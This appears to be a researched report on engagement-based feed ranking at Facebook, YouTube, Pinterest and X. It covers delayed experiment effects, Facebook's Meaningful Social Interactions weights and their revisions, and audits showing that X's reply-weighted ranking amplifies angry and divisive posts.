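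*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. But platforms typically want to know how a change will affect daily active users six months later.

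People seldom leave a service the first time it annoys them. When Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse results, they worked harder at refining their searches to finish the same task. They lost confidence and came back less often, but only gradually. In a short test that counted searches, the extra effort could have looked like higher engagement. Habits delay the loss further, since someone who opens an app every evening may continue for weeks after the feed gets worse. A subscriber may not leave until the next renewal date.

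On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users has a half-life of around a month, according to participants. This means that it takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, the share of it visible after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/30)

which is 15 percent after a week, 28 percent after two weeks and 88 percent after three months. Suppose that a change immediately raises impressions per daily user by 0.5 percent but eventually drives away 1 percent of daily users.

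| Time since the change | Impressions per daily user | Daily users | Total impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +0.5% | −0.15% | +0.35% |
| 2 weeks | +0.5% | −0.28% | +0.22% |
| 1 month | +0.5% | −0.50% | 0 |
| 3 months | +0.5% | −0.88% | −0.38% |
| 1 year | +0.5% | −1.00% | −0.50% |

A platform that looked at total impressions after two weeks would launch this change. It could detect the problem by looking at daily users, but only if it measured them precisely enough. A change that eventually reduces daily users by 0.1 percent would have reduced them by only 0.015 percent after a week, less than the 0.02 percent margin that Instagram's engineers achieved for sessions.

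Short tests also include too few infrequent users. Someone who opens the app once a month will probably not appear in a one-week test, and may react differently from people who use it every day.

Slow effects can also favour engagement ranking. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, and their time on the site was down 3 percent after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a similar experiment in 2020, time on Facebook was down an average of 20 percent over three months. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so the longer period may not explain the whole difference.

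### Reversals at Facebook and YouTube

The longest well-documented reversal comes from a Facebook experiment called the "minimal integrity holdout", which gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. The most important of the removed terms had demoted clickbait and "adsfarm" content, apparently Facebook's name for sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, these users were more active than others by most metrics, with about 0.4 percent more impressions, but after two years they were less active. Even a month-long test would therefore have supported dropping the quality terms.

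Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and do not say how large the loss was. Motyl and Ellingson (2024), in *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners*, also describe experiments in which Meta's researchers withheld protections against harmful content for at least two years. Many users became less active or quit, while those with the strongest protections became more active. Ellingson had led teams at Facebook and Instagram, but the article gives no figures and may be describing the same users as Horwitz. Facebook may also have kept adding protections for everyone else during those two years. If so, the gap in protection widened over time, and the later loss is not purely a delayed response to the original change.

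YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, which it had noticed on people's home pages in 2015. Goodrow told Doerr, for *Measure What Matters*, that watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above that of a holdout group by three months. Goodrow later wrote on YouTube's blog that watch time increased by 0.5 percent over two and a half months compared with having no limits, and didn't mention an initial fall. Both accounts could be right if watch time fell by half a percent and then rose to half a percent above the holdout, or a figure recalled from memory may have the wrong date in one of them. In both accounts, watch time was higher within about three months. If the first is right, a two-week test would probably have led YouTube to reject the change.

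The same happened when Facebook cut back on notifications. In an experiment that lasted more than a year, it sent people only relevant ones. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

Instagram has also reduced its notifications. It used to choose them by how likely people were to tap, which favours people who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose a daily user taps on 60 percent of notifications but would have visited without them, while an occasional user taps on 5 percent and would otherwise have stayed away. Only the notifications to the occasional user produce extra visits. Meta (2022) reports that choosing notifications by the extra visits they produce allowed Instagram to send substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further reduction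 that also made notifications more varied and raised engagement rates. A higher rate is weaker evidence than steady total engagement, because a platform can raise the rate just by not sending notifications that people ignore.

### How often short tests mislead

Most participants at the 2026 workshop considered reversals rare, and thought that published work exaggerates how common they are because they are more interesting than ordinary results. When Netflix reviewed 200 of its tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 percent of them. Effects more often change in size than in direction. In a Pinterest test, badges (the small counts on an app's icon) raised daily use by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent in the long run.

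But two months is too short to detect a reversal like the one Facebook reported after two years, which had not appeared after one month. Platforms also tend to stop tests that start very badly, so they have less evidence on whether such changes would have recovered. Sigerson and colleagues include changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from games among the cases where reversals are more common. Reversals could therefore be rare across all experiments but common among changes to quality signals. If Netflix's 5 percent rate of disagreement applied to a company running 10,000 experiments a year, 500 decisions a year would still be different.

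### Looking for early signs of retention

No platform can run every test for two years, so engineers look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the long-run result. The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the metric they care about, multiplied by a conversion factor if necessary. With a half-life of a month, they would multiply the effect on daily users at two weeks by about 3.6. Participants broadly agreed that this kind of surrogate is hard to improve on. But multiplying a gain by a positive number never produces a loss, so the method would have given the wrong answer for impressions in Facebook's experiment.

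Engineers can also build a model that combines several early measures. If they train it on ordinary records of behaviour, its estimates can mix the effects of the feed with differences between people. Someone with a lot of free time is likely to be active both this week and next year, whatever the platform shows them. In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, methods meant to correct for such differences often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, and sometimes got the direction wrong.

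Training on past experiments avoids much of this problem, but it requires at least as many long experiments as the model has measures, and few platforms have enough. Surrogates are also subject to Goodhart's law. One participant described a platform where engagement at seven days had predicted engagement at 60 days. A team could send everyone a notification every seventh day, which would raise the early measure without producing the lasting interest it used to indicate.

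Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins, has built surrogates into its ranker. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained the ranker to predict whether someone would save a Pin and then return to it. A return counts if the person sees the saved Pin again that day or taps on it within a week. Same-day sightings are far more common, so many returns may just be people scrolling past. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the new ranker raised the number of active users by 0.1 percent.

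The researchers warn that people who revisit early may be more active later because they were already active. Random assignment removes that problem for the overall result, so the new ranker probably brought people back. But random assignment does not prove that revisits were the reason they came back, because people also saved more Pins.

The ranking also favoured some subjects over others. People saved more Pins about beauty, architecture and entertainment and fewer about finance and health. Jiang and colleagues note that people often save Pins on health, parenting and crafts but return to them less, and that these subjects involve more real-life practice. Someone who saves a stretching routine and does it every morning may never need to open the Pin again, so a ranker that rewards revisits can undervalue it.

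In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for other early signs of retention at Pinterest. They studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two. When the researchers compared each person's clicks per Pin seen with that person's usual rate, clicking more was associated with less activity later. Without this adjustment, clicks had seemed to predict the increase in activity. Saving Pins and exploring related ones predicted more activity even with the adjustment. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the ranker to value Pins that lead to saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session.

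Pinterest also penalized Pins that people opened and closed within a second without taking any other action. This improved overall results on the home feed, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement fell among less active users. The penalty had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. Pinterest solved the problem by cutting the limit to half a second for these users, and time spent rose by 0.35 percent in a month-long test. Its home-feed tests usually last three or four weeks, so they measure less than half of the eventual effect on daily use if that effect also has a half-life of about a month.

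### Retention and users' interests

These results support an optimistic view of engagement ranking, in which a company has to offer users something worth returning to if it wants to keep them for years. Writers in Lawfare who have worked at and studied large platforms reject the common assumption that companies pursue engagement even at the expense of users' wellbeing. The Facebook and YouTube experiments fit their view in the case of clickbait and tabloid-style videos, which many people click on at first but tire of over time.

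A company's staff may still have reasons to favour the short run. Cunningham notes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute says that many employees' performance measures also depend on engagement. An engineer with such a target would have had little reason to wait three months for YouTube's watch time to recover. According to Motyl and Ellingson, public documents show that Meta often resists user protections that reduce short-term engagement.

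Maximizing retention would also do little about content that misleads people who enjoy it, such as flat-earth videos, or about false rumours that hurt people who don't use the platform.

People also come back to apps they wish they used less. Wang and colleagues treat longer sessions and quicker returns as signs of success, but both could equally describe compulsive use of Pinterest. A longer test would not distinguish the two, because a compulsive user might still be using Pinterest two years later. People also hid and reported fewer Pins during the test, which is some further evidence for Pinterest's revised penalty. But someone can use an app compulsively without objecting to any particular post, so Pinterest would also need to ask people whether they were glad they had come back.

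## Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions metric

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed to produce more "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen people's relationships and improve their wellbeing. Facebook measured progress by counting comments, reactions, reshares and similar actions. Its own researchers soon found that angry and misleading posts scored well on this measure. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

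### Why Facebook wanted more comments

Facebook gave its public reason for the metric in December 2017. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), in *Hard Questions*, reviewed research on wellbeing and concluded that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. Another study found that people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially if they were talking to close friends. This research supported encouraging conversations between people who know each other, but it provided much less evidence about arguments with strangers under news articles.

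The company also had a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never established the cause, but suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out posts by ordinary people. An employee in a training video connected the two reasons, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

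Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. It would show fewer posts from publishers and businesses, and keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

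### How the points worked

Facebook's staff had just over a month to choose the metric's weights, according to internal notes described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. In the version for early 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) or a reshare with no added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment generally qualified if it had at least five different words. Metz reports 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 or 30, depending on the kind of reply.

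Facebook then adjusted the points based on the relationship between the two people interacting. It multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

The weights came partly from a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write, and factored those predictions into the weights. The formula did not account for the content of comments, so a long insult could receive as many points as a long message of sympathy.

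A ranker has to predict the interactions that the metric counts after they happen. The table scores two posts for one viewer, using invented probabilities and the assumption that interactions between friends count in full.

| Action | Points | Friend's new job: chance | Friend's new job: score | Page's immigration story: chance | Page's immigration story: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
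| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.80 |
| Total | | | 0.70 | | 2.40 |
| After adjusting for closeness | | | × 1 = 0.70 | | × 0.3 = 0.72 |

The immigration story scores slightly higher than the new job post, even though Facebook discounts interactions between strangers by 70 percent. If a friend reshares the story and the viewer responds to that friend, the discount no longer applies and the story scores 2.40, more than three times as much as the new job post. A formula meant to favour friends could therefore favour any public posts they reshared.

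Being friends on Facebook is also a rough guide to closeness. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had removed almost all the downside of adding friends one hardly cares about, because their posts seldom appear, though other employees disagreed.

Facebook's ranker also used "downstream MSI", an estimate of the comments and shares a post would attract as people passed it on. If the viewer has a 3 percent chance of resharing the immigration story, and a reshare would earn 40 points from other people, this adds 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 to the story's score, more than its original 0.72. The viewer might see the story mainly because of how other people are likely to react to it.

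### Early results

The change worked at first by the measures Facebook cared about most. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But an internal note from November 2019 lists revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed among the things that rose in 2018. The two accounts may be based on different measures, since people also watch videos and use groups outside the feed.

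In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. According to one memo, people considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

### Complaints from publishers and parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or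 underperform".

BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the ranking. But Facebook's data partly supported the complaint. According to a memo that November, posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and the problem extended to other popular publishers. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative story may attract both. Either way, a publisher choosing stories by their results on Facebook would learn to choose provocative ones.

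Facebook researchers who visited Europe heard about a similar incentive from political parties. According to the researchers' April 2019 report, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

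Outside data only partly support this. Rewards for negative posts seem to have risen, but parties did not all respond in the same way. For a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2021), the analytics firm Sotrender examined the official pages of the main Polish parties. Negative posts became more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Sotrender did not examine unofficial pages, where much of the political fighting took place.

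Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found large increases in engagement for local Republican groups in the United States after the change, although local Democratic groups posted more often. Engagement can rise because the ranker shows posts to more people or because readers become more interested, and the public data can't distinguish between these causes.

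### Corrections, 2018 to 2021

Facebook revised the formula several times. The table gives the main changes and the effects that published accounts of the leaked documents report.

| Date | Change | Effect on bad content | Effect on usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Every emoji reaction cut from 5 points to 4 | None reported | None reported |
| April 2019 | Demotion of posts with unusually many angry reactions | None reported | None reported |
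| 2020 | Every emoji reaction cut to 1.5 | None reported | None reported |
| Spring 2020 | Downstream predictions removed for civic and health posts | Less false content in early tests | None reported |
| September 2020 | Angry reaction cut to 0; love and sad raised to 2 | Less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence | No change in activity |
| January 2021 | Weight of live video capped at 60 instead of up to 600 | None reported | None reported |
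| August 2021 | Wider tests of giving predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts | None reported | None reported |

Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and showed stronger feeling. An employee warned at the time that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg once advised a user to express dislike with the angry face, even though using it would lead Facebook to show similar posts more often.

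In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weights of the reactions most associated with such posts, but Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute because it would have meant valuing some emotions more than others. The worry was reasonable because, as one employee pointed out, posts that make people angry may be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government. But giving every emotion five points was also a judgement, since it treated anger as a sign that people wanted more such posts.

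Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, and in September 2020 Facebook stopped counting them. Public relations also influenced the decision. According to a July 2020 document, staff asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

Activity on Facebook did not suffer when angry reactions stopped counting toward a post's score, partly because they were relatively rare. People used the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion uses of "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 percent of the points from these three sources. Removing them made little difference to most posts but took away a larger share of the score of posts that made people angry. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accuses the Washington Post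 of misinforming readers about the weights, since the engineers were choosing a value for five new signals at once. Love was about 25 times as common as anger, so the original weight did far more to promote posts that people loved.

How much the September change reduced bad content is unclear, because the published accounts give no figures and Facebook changed other weights at the same time. For instance, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. With only the reaction weights changed, the immigration story in the earlier example would still outscore the new job post, 0.60 to 0.58, because three-quarters of its original points came from comments. The social media chief of Confederation, a far-right Polish party that did well under what he called a "hate algorithm", said in 2021 that he hadn't noticed much impact.

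Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that had travelled beyond their authors' friends and followers. A year later, Facebook stopped using predictions of downstream reshares to rank civic and health posts.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, she reported his position as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Changes meant to correct the metric were therefore judged by their effect on it. A feed with fewer posts that start arguments will usually get fewer comments, so a successful fix could easily be rejected. In August 2021, however, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave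 less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking the feed, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the leaked notes, describes a plan to test broader changes in countries at risk of violence. One group of users would get a feed without downstream predictions for any kind of post. In a second group, Facebook would demote posts that people had reshared at least twice, and in a third it would slow down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares. Each test would last a month. The tests covered all kinds of posts because a rule limited to civic posts missed the many that Facebook's software failed to identify as civic in these countries. Facebook had already demoted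 long chains of reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content. The note does not give the experiment's results.

Facebook tried to offset the metric's effects with demotions, some of which cut a post's score in half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed, so the demotions failed on some of the posts that Facebook's ranker promoted most strongly.

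### Facebook's reply and the leaked evidence

Facebook told Metz that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", because it had already been using likes, comments and shares to rank posts. It said it had based the metric on extensive research, tested three versions on some of its users before launch, and kept refining the formula afterwards. But a test on some users gives publishers and parties little reason to change what they post. The shift towards attacks that the Polish party described would probably begin only after launch, when the new ranking determined how many people the party could reach. Testing more versions in the same way would not have solved this problem.

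Facebook pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before it existed. It also argued that polarization isn't rising everywhere the site is popular, as it would be if Facebook were the main cause. These are good arguments against blaming Facebook for most political division. But the internal researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and encouraged people to make more of them. This could be true even in a country where polarization was falling.

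The documents are strong evidence of what the weights were, what staff feared and which proposals managers rejected, but weaker evidence of effects. Many are proposals or comments by individual employees, and accounts of them often report that something rose or fell without giving the amount. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* describes a collection of more than 1,300 documents, which Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published only in part and with redactions to protect privacy. They left out two instalments of a series of notes explaining the MSI metric. Haugen had worked on the civic integrity team, so the collection may contain more about the metric's failures than its successes. Even so, Peretti's complaint, the parties' accounts and Facebook's own analyses of reshares and angry reactions all support the same conclusion.

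### From friends' posts to recommended video

Facebook began to depend less on the metric within months. In April 2018 it found that MSI ranking was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India, and that showing more recommended video could make up the loss. By the end of September it was combining MSI with video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that maximizing MSI no longer increased visits, and that improving the ranking of public content would be more effective.

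People also saw less news, which *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes to later changes in the ranking.

Posts from friends and family made up 57 percent of what Americans saw in the feed in 2021, according to Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). In the first quarter of 2026, posts from friends made up 19.2 percent of views and posts from accounts and groups the viewer had no connection to made up 39 percent, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*. The categories overlap, and Meta counts a post as recommended before checking the other categories, so the figure for friends may be a little low. Even adding every post from groups that people had joined would raise it only to 33.5 percent.

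The leaked weights end in 2021, and Meta has not said how much comments and reactions between friends now count. They have fewer chances to affect ranking in a feed where most posts come from someone other than a friend. In January 2018, Mosseri, who went on to run Instagram, told CNN that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform". Meta now presents longer viewing as an achievement again. In *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that better ranking, including richer data on watch time, raised time spent on Instagram's Reels by more than 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

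## Replies, anger and stated values on X

The public learned Facebook's weights from leaked documents, but X has published its own twice, in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and in August 2026. Both versions give a predicted reply at least ten times the weight of a predicted like. People reply both to posts they enjoy and to posts that infuriate them, and the weight is the same in either case.

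### The weights of 2023

Twitter's 2023 ranker predicted ten user actions and weighted them. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Opening a conversation and staying for two minutes had a weight of 10, and watching half of a video 0.005. Negative feedback had a weight of −74 and a report −369. Twitter originally made a reply worth 27 reposts, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, but halved that figure soon after publishing it.

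Suppose a post irritates a user, and there is a 4 percent chance they will reply. The reply term adds 0.54 to the post's score, more than the 0.5 it would get if the user were certain to like it. But a 1 percent chance of negative feedback would subtract 0.74. On these two terms alone, an irritating post gains whenever the user is more than 5.5 times as likely to reply to it as to give negative feedback. The ranking will therefore tend to show more of these posts to people who argue with them and fewer to people who hide them.

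In his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan welcomed the large negative weights because they let people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. He also found that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. He warned that reach also depends on how users respond, so the multiplier did not mean two to four times as many readers.

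### One model in place of hand-built features

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system. According to helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm*, the old one used hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are quantities that engineers choose and calculate for the model. For example, it grouped people into communities by interest. The new ranker is a single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. It makes its fifteen predictions about a post from the user's past actions. X wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

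X had removed engineers' judgement from the ranker's predictions, but the August code shows that engineers still make many of the decisions about how to use them. JOPR found that the ranker was by then making about sixty predictions, each with a weight that X's staff had set. X adds up the weighted predictions to score each post, then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third keeps 43.75 percent.

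PPC Land (2026) reported that the January release lacked the weights, the trained model, the training data and the advertising code, which Elon Musk had promised to include. Researchers said the release did not offer useful transparency, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In May, according to the engineer Ludovico Bessi, X added a small trained model that anyone can run and code for placing ads. X released the weights in August.

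| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual (someone the user follows who follows back) | 13.5 | 20 |
| Negative feedback ("not interested" in 2026) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A stranger's irritating post now needs a user to be 8.6 times as likely to reply as to mark it "not interested", up from 5.5, though the two columns aren't fully comparable because their models make different predictions.

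The posts people see depend on both the weights and what the full model has learned from private data, so researchers have collected people's actual feeds to find out which posts appear.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

In February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its weights, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users for the audit they describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed while it covered the page so the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed.

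Participants rated all the posts in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also said how far left or right it was, whether it expressed animosity towards people on the other political side, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

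The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means that the ranked feed scored higher.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | 0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | | 0.24 |
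| Reader's view of the out-group | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | 0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would make the average ranked post angrier than about 68 percent of chronological ones, and an effect of 0.24 would put it above about 59 percent. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

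Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet the participants only slightly preferred its posts overall to those in their chronological feeds, and they wanted its political posts less. Ranking seems to have improved the selection of posts a little in general. The result for political posts is what one would expect if the qualities that attract engagement to them conflict with what users value, enough for ranking to make the selection worse.

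The ranked feed also contained posts from strangers, which complicates the comparison. According to *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026), Twitter said in 2023 that about half of the feed came from accounts the user followed. Some of the difference may therefore come from adding strangers' posts, and a feed that ranked only followed accounts might have done better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. However, labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results for the posts' content, so the findings don't depend only on how readers judged an author's tone. If Twitter's ranking had already encouraged people to write angrier posts, the chronological feed would contain them too, and the audit would understate the full effect.

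Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored the roughly twenty posts each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Posts in these feeds expressed less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity than those ranked highest by Twitter.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. The drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after reading Twitter's selection. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make each reader's feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. The small pool of posts may exaggerate this problem. Users might welcome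 civil posts from opponents, but few were available among the twenty posts, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement.

### Arguing with posts one disagrees with

The audit did not establish which of the ten predictions brought in the angry posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that it was the prediction of replies. In September and October 2024, they collected the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American users, matched to national proportions by ethnicity, gender and party. Each user completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and the researchers assessed which of those values the posts expressed.

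Posts from followed accounts reflected users' values, but the posts X's ranking was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the mismatch was greater among Democrats. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* attributes the mismatch to people being more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein told 404 Media, more narrowly, that the meaningful conflict with people's values appeared when they replied.

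Replies were only 6.8 percent of interactions, but a heavy weight can still give them a large share of the ranking score. If the other 93.2 percent were all likes and the ranker predicted both at their actual rates, replies would supply about 66 percent of the points from the two actions under the 2023 weights, and about 42 percent under the ordinary weights of August 2026. X had published no weights for 2024, so the true share at the time of the study is unknown. The comparable share for Facebook's angry reactions was under 2 percent.

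In this observational study, the researchers did not change anyone's feed or the weight of a reply, so they could not show that replying caused the mismatch. Democrats may have seen more posts they disagreed with because X carried more right-wing content, regardless of what they replied to. An experiment described by Nature Asia (2026) found that X's ranking showed people more conservative and activist posts. Democrats may also be quicker to argue. Epstein told 404 Media that deciding between these explanations would take more research.

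A general questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what people want to read. Someone who values tolerance might want to follow an intolerant politician's speeches, but the method would count those posts as misaligned. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking users about each post. Their study and Epstein's have different weaknesses, and both found that X's ranking favours posts that conflict with something users say they want. Milli's audit found this only for political posts.

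### Friends' posts and the reply boost

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to show people's posts to more of their mutuals. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that data on mutuals had been missing, which made the reply section feel "more like a battleground". The tweak added a hand-built rule about mutuals six months after X announced that it had removed hand-built features.

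Bier had left the job by the time 404 Media reported on Epstein's study in August. Bier responded on X that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, posts designed to make people angry. X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. In July the company had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had reduced ragebait about tenfold.

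That figure comes from the company, and Bier neither defined ragebait nor provided any data in the post. The published code also does not match the description of the boost. JOPR found that X adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 when a mutual writes an original post, which raises the weight fourfold to 20. Bier may have been referring to the 15 added points, or X may have changed the boost before it published the weights.

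The change moves friends' posts above provocative ones. Suppose a user has a 4 percent chance of replying angrily to a stranger's post and a 1 percent chance of replying to a friend's. Counting only replies, the stranger's post scores 0.04 × 5 × 0.75 = 0.15 both before and after the change, while the friend's post rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Someone with few mutuals would see little benefit, and the change boosts friends' infuriating posts as much as their other posts.

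Users' reports vary. In the blogger thezvi's feed, the share of posts from followed accounts rose from 27 percent in April to 37 percent after the July change, so strangers' share fell by about one-seventh. If most ragebait comes from strangers, a tenfold reduction in ragebait in that feed would also have required X to choose very different posts from strangers. Other users said their feeds had become almost entirely mutuals, which some found excessive. Engadget's reporter doubted Bier's claim based on a personal feed (*Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). A few feeds can't settle the matter, but X could by publishing the results of a randomized test.

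X has since built a more direct remedy, an AI check that labels posts that seem to push people to reply. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their rank in the home feed. Mick found that X had begun looking up the labels by early December but could not confirm that the ranking used them, because one switch is missing from the public code. The label may miss many provocative posts, since an insult can draw hundreds of replies without asking for any.

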